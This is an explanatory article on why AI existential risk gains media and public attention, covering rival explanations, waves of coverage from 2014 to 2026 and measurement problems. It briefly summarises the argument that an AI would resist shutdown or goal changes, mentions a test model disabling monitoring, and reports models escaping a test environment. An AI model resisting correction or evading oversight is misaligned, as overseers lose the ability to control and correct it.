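# Why AI existential risk draws public attention: media amplification, expert warnings and rapid change

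## What does it mean to explain attention to AI existential risk?

The existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Specialists have argued over it for decades. Since 2014 it has also reached newspapers, opinion polls and parliaments in waves, the largest in September 2026. Explaining this attention requires evidence about journalists, executives, researchers, campaigners and their audiences, while the size of the risk depends on the machines and what people do with them. Much of the public dispute consists of people using evidence about one of these questions to answer the other.

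The idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence is much older than the widespread attention to it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and then to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960. Because the idea had been around for so long, its existence alone cannot explain why so many people noticed it when they did.

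### Existential risk and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the usual definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks*. It is a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts the possibilities into four classes. Humanity might die out early, survive but stagnate permanently (for instance, after a collapse from which it never recovers), reach advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

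Most people who discuss existential risk have extinction in mind. Bostrom noted this in 2013, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the same usage among both believers and critics and proposed to follow it. Kasirzadeh, however, distinguishes a sudden, "decisive" catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes people passively ceding control to AI systems under "loss of control". A researcher who searches a news archive for the word "extinction" will miss most articles about these slower scenarios.

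Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, was an intellect far cleverer than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban, defines it in nearly the same way, as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

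In Swoboda and colleagues' version, the argument that such a system could escape human control goes roughly as follows, and no step involves malice. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep running, keep that goal and gather resources, because these help it achieve more of the goal. If it can also improve its own design, it may quickly surpass human ability. Its makers then notice that it is doing something they did not intend, and try to switch it off or change its goal. The system resists because being switched off would defeat its goal, and it probably wins because it plans and persuades far better than they do.

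Experts disagree about whether this could happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, it could happen only if a system were able to undermine human control, had a propensity to do so, and were deployed where it had the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

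### Five things that people call attention

Attention is the measurable notice a subject gets in articles, searches, views and speeches. It is distinct from belief, because someone who reads articles about AI extinction and thinks they are all nonsense is still giving the subject attention.

People who say that AI existential risk is getting more attention may mean any of five things. News volume is the number of articles or broadcasts that mention it. Searches and views record what people look up and watch online. The share of AI coverage is the proportion of all AI news that mentions extinction. Public worry is what people tell pollsters they feel, and writers often cite it as a form of attention, though strictly it is a state of mind. Political attention covers speeches, hearings and bills.

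Fear of AI and talk about that fear are easy to confuse. On 15 September 2026, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, introduced the subject to American public radio listeners by saying that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Repeated polls would show a surge of fear, while counts of news stories would show a surge of talk about it, which could happen without more people becoming afraid.

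An invented country shows how far the measures can part. Suppose that a company there releases a very popular chatbot between one January and the next, and that researchers collect these figures:

| Measure | First January | Second January |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI of any kind | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Articles that mention AI extinction | 50 | 200 |
| Share of AI articles that mention it | 5% | 5% |
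| Online searches for it | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Adults who say they worry about it | 30% | 30% |
| Speeches in parliament that mention it | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the number of articles about AI rises from 1,000 to 4,000 and the number about AI extinction rises from 50 to 200, while voters and politicians become no more concerned about extinction. It would be true both that coverage of extinction has quadrupled and that journalists are no more drawn to it than before. To explain the increase, a researcher need only explain why AI became big news, since extinction's share of the coverage stayed at 5%. If the total had stayed at 1,000 while the extinction stories rose to 200, the share would have risen to 20%, and the researcher would need a cause specific to extinction. The share can also mislead, because it would double if AI news halved to 500 articles and the extinction stories stayed at 50.

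Different measures of attention may also have different causes. One popular video can multiply searches, because people look things up out of curiosity. A legislator may take up the subject after meeting with a lobbyist, even if most voters have never heard of it.

The explanation also depends on the comparison being made. "Why does extinction get attention rather than lost jobs?" and "Why does it get attention this month rather than last month?" have different answers. For years, companies may have had a commercial motive to talk about the power of their products. That could help explain why the subject persists, but an unchanged motive is a poor explanation for a jump in attention within one week.

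### The rival explanations

According to the media amplification explanation, editors, broadcasters and the people who run social platforms favour frightening, simple stories. Repetition then makes the subject seem important (agenda-setting), and the stories' claims seem more plausible as more people repeat them (an availability cascade).

Others attribute the attention to commercial hype. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to be worth buying. Richard Seymour agrees in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and adds that the talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing.

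Another explanation is that the experts who build and study these systems are alarmed and say so. The public listens to them much as it would to geologists who warned about a volcano.

Another explanation is that AI changes too quickly for experts to agree on what one system means before the next arrives. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz used "postnormal" to describe conditions in which facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and decisions urgent. In these conditions, people outside the laboratories join an argument that specialists cannot settle.

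Finally, campaign groups with staff and money use petitions, polls and advertising to bring AI existential risk to the attention of the public and politicians. The Future of Life Institute openly says its petition aims to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

These explanations can all be true at once. A researcher's warning draws no measurable attention if only friends hear it, and television producers need guests to interview. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought the prediction absurd but accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies think. He complained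 that the media too rarely separate that kind of testimony from speculation. So even a critic of the coverage has to mention both the insider and the broadcaster to describe what happened.

Other pairings are just as common. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress investors", which makes the press part of how the hype works. Hardin's (2026) announcement of the Future of Life Institute's petition, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first among the signatories and mentions a poll in its headline. The campaign group thus supplied an expert warning and a fresh news item in the same announcement.

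A few writers argue for a single source. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. The fact that Butler, Turing and Wiener had no AI industry to serve weakens this as an account of the story's origin. It could still explain why the story is so prominent now, but that would have to be judged on evidence from recent years.

Where a warning and whatever spread it were both necessary, it makes more sense to ask how much attention there would have been without one of them than what percentage each produced. Nobody can observe that directly, and timing is weak evidence of it. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was also growing. Critics have taken this to mean that talk of doom brought in money. Swoboda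 and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, found no evidence that it did, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Either explanation is consistent with the two rising together.

### Drivers and warrants

A driver is a cause of attention. A warrant is the evidence and argument that would justify the attention, whatever caused it. If researchers find that a model disables its monitoring software in a test, the finding is some evidence about the danger, and it also becomes a driver once a newspaper reports it. A film star's fear of robots may draw a lot of attention without justifying any of it, and a careful technical paper can provide a warrant even if nobody reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* discusses a similar distinction that philosophers of science have long made between the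 "context of discovery" (how someone came to an idea) and the "context of justification" (whether the idea holds up).

Logicians say that judging whether a claim is true solely by where it came from commits the genetic fallacy (*Genetic Fallacy*, 2018). Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who supports a position on gun control only because a study showed that she could not win otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If she had taken the same position at a cost to her campaign funds, we might admire her, but that would not make it right either. It would be the same fallacy to conclude that the danger from AI is invented because executives profit from the warnings, or that it is real because a researcher gave up a fortune to speak.

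But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true, and Klement's paper is mainly about when. If a belief came from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, that is a good reason to think it true. Learning that a belief came from an unreliable process helps a critic much less. A magic eight-ball is unreliable, but it still answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right, and such processes are rare.

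As an invented example, suppose an executive has an 80% chance of warning of extinction whether or not the danger is real, because the executive benefits from the warning either way. Hearing it should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. Now suppose a speaker with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of giving the warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. This warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who began with an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety.

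People often argue that because so many informed people fear AI, there must be some truth to the fear. Klement calls this "self-referential abduction", which means inferring that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. Anyone who offers a better explanation, such as profit or pressure to conform, undermines that inference without committing a fallacy. The belief may still be true, and other arguments for it, including the one about misspecified goals, are unaffected.

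Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to stop the race to superintelligence, reply similarly to the charge of hype. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on their book's website, they grant that whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger matters a little in deciding how far to trust the executives. But they argue that it reveals little about the danger, which people can judge only by examining the technology. They add that academics with no corporate incentive were giving the warning years before the companies existed. That weakens hype as an explanation of where the belief came from, but hype could still have made the belief famous. Yudkowsky and Soares have a cause and a book to promote, so their motives also bear a little on how far to trust them, but not much on the danger.

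People tend to explain the attention in ways that fit their view of the risk. In WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman discussed one set of narratives that maximises the power of AI and another that minimises it. Before looking at any evidence about attention, someone who thinks AI is overrated will find hype a natural explanation for the warnings, and someone who thinks it is extremely powerful will find sincere alarm just as natural.

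Wide attention to AI existential risk does not confirm the danger. If editors would have run a story whether or not it was sound, readers learn nothing about AI from how often they see it, and a thousand articles repeating one interview add no evidence beyond that interview. The lack of attention before 2014 was no better a guide to the risk, since few people outside specialist circles had considered the question.

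## When has the subject drawn attention, and how much?

Attention to AI existential risk rose in 2014 and 2015, rose again in the spring of 2023, and fell during 2024. It seems to have recovered a little in 2025 and reached its highest level yet in September 2026. No single data series covers all of these waves, so comparing them requires combining newspaper archives, search data and view counts, each with its own faults.

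### Thirty years of one newspaper

The longest systematic record covers The New York Times. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million of its articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how closely it concerned AI and how hopeful it was, and chose from a list any hopes or fears it expressed. The list included the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

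AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the fear of losing control of AI appeared in a growing share of AI articles, so the boom in AI news cannot by itself explain its rise. In the last years of the study, that share was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

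This trend is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label even if only one of the three workers had ticked it. When they tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks, however, would have missed two-fifths of the real cases. They then trained a program on the labels and ran it over Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where it found the same upward trend. So the long rise is more believable than the figure for any one year.

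AI coverage began to rise about five years before the first famous warnings, and Fast and Horvitz were unsure why. They noted the recent revival of neural networks and a front-page story in the newspaper about a meeting at Asilomar, in California. At the meeting, a panel of computer scientists co-chaired by Horvitz had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

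### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traced the phrase "existential risk" in the British press using Nexis, a news database. Her earliest match was a 2007 piece about a television series on the future. In 2012, the astronomer Martin Rees and two colleagues set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies.

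The first real wave of attention began with the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood thriller about a superintelligent machine. On 1 May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the film to argue in The Independent that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking warned that it could end the human race. Nerlich noticed that Musk's name appeared more often in these articles from 2015, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom. In Fast and Horvitz's data, "doomsday" joined the keywords most strongly associated with AI articles between 2010 and 2015.

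Part of this wave of attention concerned autonomous weapons rather than superintelligence. In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against such weapons, and newspapers reported it together with his remark about the end of the human race. A search for "Hawking", "AI" and "danger" would return articles on both subjects.

The British papers kept covering the subject afterwards. Nerlich saw a clear upturn in English-language coverage from around 2017, when Musk was calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and DeepMind's programs were mastering the board game Go. But she counted articles rather than measuring their share of coverage, and AI was in the news generally. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites an earlier study that found AI coverage of all kinds peaked in 2018. The upturn may have had little to do with extinction in particular.

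### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote, in an article excerpted on the site OODA Loop, that within six months of the release public discussion had moved from chatbots that write funny sea shanties to AI that could cause human extinction.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than a thousand prominent people had signed it by 1 April, and the total later passed 30,000. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including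 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept it to 22 words because the signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review.

Observers disagreed about how much attention the press paid. On the day of the statement, CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their homepages. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic of the warnings recalled a flood of doomsday stories in the same months, with "THE END OF HUMANITY" on the cover of TIME. Neither writer counted articles, and their judgements of the coverage depended partly on their opinions of the risk. CNN's writer thought the danger might be real and the coverage far too small, while Freethink's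 thought the coverage absurd.

The available counts suggest that extinction was a minority theme even then. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* searches articles from before and after ChatGPT's release for sets of words that signal danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "safe". The share of AI articles with at least one of these sets rose by about a fifth, from 37.7% to 44.8%, but this includes every kind of danger, from biased software to human extinction. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common, and a keyword search can't show which risks the writers meant.

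For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in about 7% of the articles that mentioned harms, far less often than social and legal risks. Because that figure covers nearly three years, the share could have been much higher in May and June 2023. A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), also suggests that existential risk received limited coverage. Coders read 74 articles and put nine of them mainly under "risk", and articles about long-term risks increased less than articles about short-term ones.

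Some coverage of the pause letter also concerned subjects other than existential risk. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), many of the letter's expert signatories said they had wanted the public to pay attention but were more concerned with present-day problems than with extinction.

Politicians took up the subject some months after the newspapers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). In November, five months after the extinction statement, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Times had reported in June that the United States would join an effort there to rein in "existential" AI risk.

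### The lull

The decline was visible within a year. On 16 May 2024, after chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, which said the industry had stopped listening to people who warned of AI catastrophe. It also said the public found catastrophe increasingly far-fetched after growing used to the limits and frustrations of real AI tools.

Resignations are a rough measure of how attention changed, because several safety researchers left frontier labs and posted similar warnings on X. Lichtenberg (2026) collected the view counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken second place to products drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about one million views in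 48 hours. Sharma's count covers only those two days, so the real drop may be smaller than it looks.

The public was still interested in AI itself. In February 2026, the month Sharma resigned, an investor's post on X about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", drew more than 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), a hostile commentary on the AI industry. If that figure is right, the post's audience was about a hundred times the size of the audience for Sharma's safety warning.

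The lull was not equally deep everywhere. Techdirt's *2024*, written by a critic of the warnings, describes 2024 as a year when AI panic "flooded the zone" and caused a backlash. Her evidence was mostly proposals for legislation and regulation, including one to ban open-source models above a computing threshold that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. Policy specialists could therefore have been fighting over extinction while most people heard little about it. Still, people do not seem to have forgotten the subject. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports small surveys in which the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction was 12% in April 2023 and 15% a year later.

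In 2025 two publications revived the argument. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which rejects the arguments of both, described a "dramatic resurgence of existential-risk claims" that year. El Louadi did not measure how much attention those claims received.

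Some people evidently noticed little discussion of the subject in early 2026. On 24 March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, released a podcast with Soares as its guest, titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The introduction described the pause letter and the travelling "godfathers" of AI. It also included the remark that "we moved on", and an account of how people had started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Six months later, WNYC was asking how extinction had entered the debate.

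In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg judged that neither this letter nor the earlier resignations produced anything like September's political response. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had passed 110 million views by September 9.

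| When | Trigger | Best available measure | Comparable figure for another wave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | *Superintelligence*; Hawking and Musk | Loss of control in AI articles at over three times its 1980s share (Fast and Horvitz) | No, the series ends in 2016 |
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter, Hinton, extinction statement | AI articles with words of danger up from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT | No, and it covers all dangers |
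| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | None | No |
| May 2024 (lull) | Leike's resignation | 6.1 million views | Yes, other resignation posts |
| 2025 | *AI 2027*; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | None | No |
| February 2026 (lull) | Sharma's resignation | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Yes, other resignation posts |
| July 2026 | AI company employees' letter | Over 1,100 signatures, which show support more than attention | No |
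| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Over 110 million views | Yes, other resignation posts |

### Faults in the measures

Google Trends data goes back to 2004 and could help fill the gaps, but it doesn't give the number of searches. Google sets the busiest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else against it. Suppose searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023. A chart drawn that summer would show 100 for that month. If the term's share of all searches were ten times as large in September 2026, a new chart would show 10 for May 2023, and the 2014 wave might round down to zero. Google can also drop very rare queries, so a zero in an early year may mean only that few people searched.

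Indices for two different terms are not directly comparable either if they are collected separately. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a statistical study of how the public responds to AI innovation, dealt with this by combining 20 AI-related terms into one index of American interest. The index had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but that figure is based on only three points in time. Three pairs of random, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about six times in ten. The index also covers AI in general, so even a perfect correlation would be little evidence of public attention to extinction risk.

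A 2025 spike in Google Trends data has no known cause and could easily be mistaken for a wave of public interest. A contributor to the forum LessWrong pointed out in *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* that interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and then fell straight back to its earlier trend. Another contributor suggested that the cause was a European Commission consultation that opened on 6 June, but admitted that the sudden end did not fit well. Public interest rarely rises and falls so abruptly, so a change in how Google gathered or processed the data seems at least as likely.

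AI has also begun to distort the measures of interest in AI. A chatbot may run several searches to answer one question, and *Could query fan-outs impact Google Trends demand data*, by the marketing agency Assertive Media, suggests that these searches may inflate recent Google Trends figures. Its evidence is a single search term, "seo", which rose sharply after twenty quiet years. Wikipedia page views, by contrast, could understate interest. *Wikipedia's human traffic drops 8% as AI takes the wheel* (Çıtak, 2025) attributes the one-year drop to people getting answers from AI and social media instead.

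Researchers who collect articles from news archives often can't recover all of them. Allaham and colleagues began with 1,218,058 links from GDELT, a project that monitors online news worldwide. They deliberately kept only the 163,314 from national news outlets with a known political leaning, using a list from another archive, Media Cloud. Paywalls and missing pages then stopped them from reading nearly three-quarters of these, which left 42,853 texts. Older links are more likely to be dead, so someone who collects articles today will probably recover less of the 2014 wave than of the 2023 one. Archives also add and lose outlets. If a database doubles the number of newspapers it includes, its count of extinction stories can double even if no newspaper changes its coverage. Fast and Horvitz avoided this problem by studying one newspaper and dividing their counts by its total output, but they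 then had to treat its readers as a proxy for the public.

Article counts depend as much on the search terms as on the archive. Nerlich searched for "existential risk" together with AI and found more than 2,000 English-language articles between 2005 and 8 June 2023, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The extinction statement does not contain that phrase, so the search would have missed a report that only quoted the statement, but it would have included an article that called climate change an existential risk and mentioned AI in passing. The total is a sign that the subject was well established by 2023, but it is a poor measure of any one wave of attention.

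View counts are more consistent, but a view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen. Lichtenberg treats 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts", although one person can see a post several times.

### Peaks, declines and a higher peak

Despite these faults, the record shows a pattern. Attention jumps within days or weeks, usually around a warning from someone with standing. It falls off within about a year, and the next great peak can be far higher. Coxon's post, for example, had about 18 times as many views as Leike's. The jumps are well documented, but the evidence for the declines comes mostly from journalists' impressions and two resignation posts. The evidence for the higher peak comes from one platform, though the political response in September also supports it.

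Any explanation of the attention has to account for this pattern. Companies wanted publicity, editors liked frightening stories and researchers had private fears during the lull too, so none of these alone explains the timing. Neither does progress in AI alone, because the models kept improving throughout the lull. Leike and Sharma had given much the same warning as Coxon on the same platform, so the difference in their audiences must have come largely from something other than what they said.

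## How do news media and social platforms amplify it?

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the American press of spending weeks telling the public that software was about to kill everyone. In May 2023 CNN had made the opposite complaint, that news organisations were barely reporting experts' warnings. Both complaints concern amplification, the idea that journalists and platforms make the audience for a warning much larger or smaller than it would otherwise be. Scholars developed most of the theory decades before chatbots, while studying elections, pollution and nuclear power.

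### What makes a warning newsworthy

Editors have room for only a small fraction of possible stories. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge listed qualities that help a story get chosen, including bad news, surprise, famous people and scale. Media scholars call these qualities news values. Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could end the human race had all four, while a finding that a chatbot gives slightly worse answers in Welsh has perhaps one.

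Readers encourage the media's taste for bad news. Matthew Hutson, in a remark highlighted by Freethink, said people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news". In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues found support for a weaker version of this claim in experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors different headlines for the same stories. Across about 105,000 headlines, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%. This effect is small and concerns negative words in general rather than threats to humanity. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) suspect that the move from print to online reading has encouraged sensational headlines, because outlets now rely more on headlines to attract readers.

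Reporters also need an event to write about. The danger from superintelligence changes little from day to day, so they wait for a letter, a resignation or a film premiere. Xian, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found that coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates, according to a summary in *Setting the AI Agenda*.

Being famous seems to get people into these stories more than being alarmed about AI does. Carma, a media-monitoring company, summarized 12,000 articles from 2025 in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing*. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, and Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic presents itself as the cautious one, 4%. These figures cover all AI news, though, and the ranking might be different in stories about extinction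 alone.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested how strongly the news directs people's attention during the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the news available to those voters. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the media have much more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues, an effect they called agenda-setting.

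A correlation can't show whether news coverage influenced the voters or the voters influenced the coverage. Later Swedish research described in *Setting the AI Agenda* tracked issues over time and found that those with more coverage came to seem more important to the public. Coverage had no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. If the same holds for AI, a low, steady level of coverage about extinction would do little to make the issue seem more important, and agenda-setting would work mainly when coverage peaks.

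*Setting the AI Agenda* examines who gets to write about AI in newspapers. Coders classified 74 Swedish opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 by whether their core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk (including existential ones) or no risk. Eleven pieces, or 15%, concerned long-term risk, against 31 on short-term risk and 32 on none. No politician, campaign organisation or computer scientist wrote any of the eleven, although computer scientists wrote more of the 74 pieces than people from any other academic discipline. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven. In a small country, a few persistent writers can supply much of the debate about extinction if editors keep publishing them.

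News stories also frame the subjects they cover. Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how bad it is and what to do about it. The most common frame for AI extinction is the bomb. Musk used it in his tweet about "nukes", and Nerlich also found Bostrom comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three newspapers studied. Either comparison may be apt, but a reader who thinks of AI as a bomb will naturally think of treaties and inspectors, while one who thinks of it as a faulty product will think of recalls and lawsuits.

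Outlets with different politics can frame the same risk very differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 7,893 articles about AI harms by the political leaning of the American outlets that published them. In the category covering failures and limitations of AI systems, left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as ChatGPT, with its easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about mass harm and the end of humankind. However, Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-wing and right-wing British outlets.

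These frames compete with one another. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals with a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. It describes "framing contests", in which people promote rival frames, attack the legitimacy of the others and try to show that their own fits what an audience already cares about. One of the main contests it found is over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The interviewees used frames partly to cope with more news about AI than anyone could follow, and a simple frame such as the bomb has an advantage with readers in that position.

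Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues identified four competing narratives about AI in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), one focuses on existential risk, an "accelerationist" one holds that AI's benefits far outweigh its minimal risks, a third gives priority to immediate harms such as deepfakes, and a "balanced" one would address both immediate and existential risks. Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46% of articles about generative AI were negative. Fear of extinction does not account for all of this negative coverage, since people who consider extinction a distraction also write negative articles.

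### From one warning to a cascade

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar while some serious ones cause hardly any. In their account, which borrows terms from radio, an accident or a report sends out a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials and neighbours. Each station picks out part of the signal, simplifies it, adds an interpretation and passes it on. People then respond by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding a law, and these responses have effects far beyond the original event. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the nuclear industry. Stations can also weaken a signal, as with radon gas, which causes many lung cancers but gets little news coverage.

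Most of these steps are visible in 2023. Researchers signed letters, newspapers reported them, and Rishi Sunak announced a summit, which newspapers also reported. Some of the signal changes as it is passed on. A columnist in the Church Times complained that The Times had attributed to one speaker almost the opposite of his view. But the theory is better at describing what happened than at predicting it, because any rise in attention can be put down to stations amplifying the signal and any fall to stations weakening it.

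*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, starts from the finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A Fox News column illustrates this. It discusses an article in which Yoshua Bengio says he has had trouble sleeping for fear that AI will engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity, while Meta's AI chief predicts a new era of prosperity. The columnist bets that readers will remember Bengio.

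Two kinds of social influence can then spread the claim. People who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence, so each new believer makes the claim look better supported. Suppose an engineer gives a warning and a journalist repeats it. A politician who hears both may count two sources, and a voter who also hears the politician repeat it may count three, although only the engineer knew anything about AI. Other people go along with a claim, or stop questioning it, because they don't want to look foolish or callous. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off this process "availability entrepreneurs".

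Nothing in the process checks whether the claim is true. Kuran and Sunstein worried mostly about panics over minor hazards, but they accepted that a cascade can also draw public attention to a real, neglected danger. The fear of looking foolish can hide concern as well as exaggerate it. If researchers keep their worries to themselves because colleagues would laugh at them, the public will hear less concern than researchers feel. A few respected people speaking up can then prompt many others to voice their worries at once.

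### How platforms rank posts

Social platforms can amplify a post without an editor choosing it. Most of them predict how each user will react to each post and show the posts likely to get the most reaction first. Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023. The code estimated the probability that a user would take various actions, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

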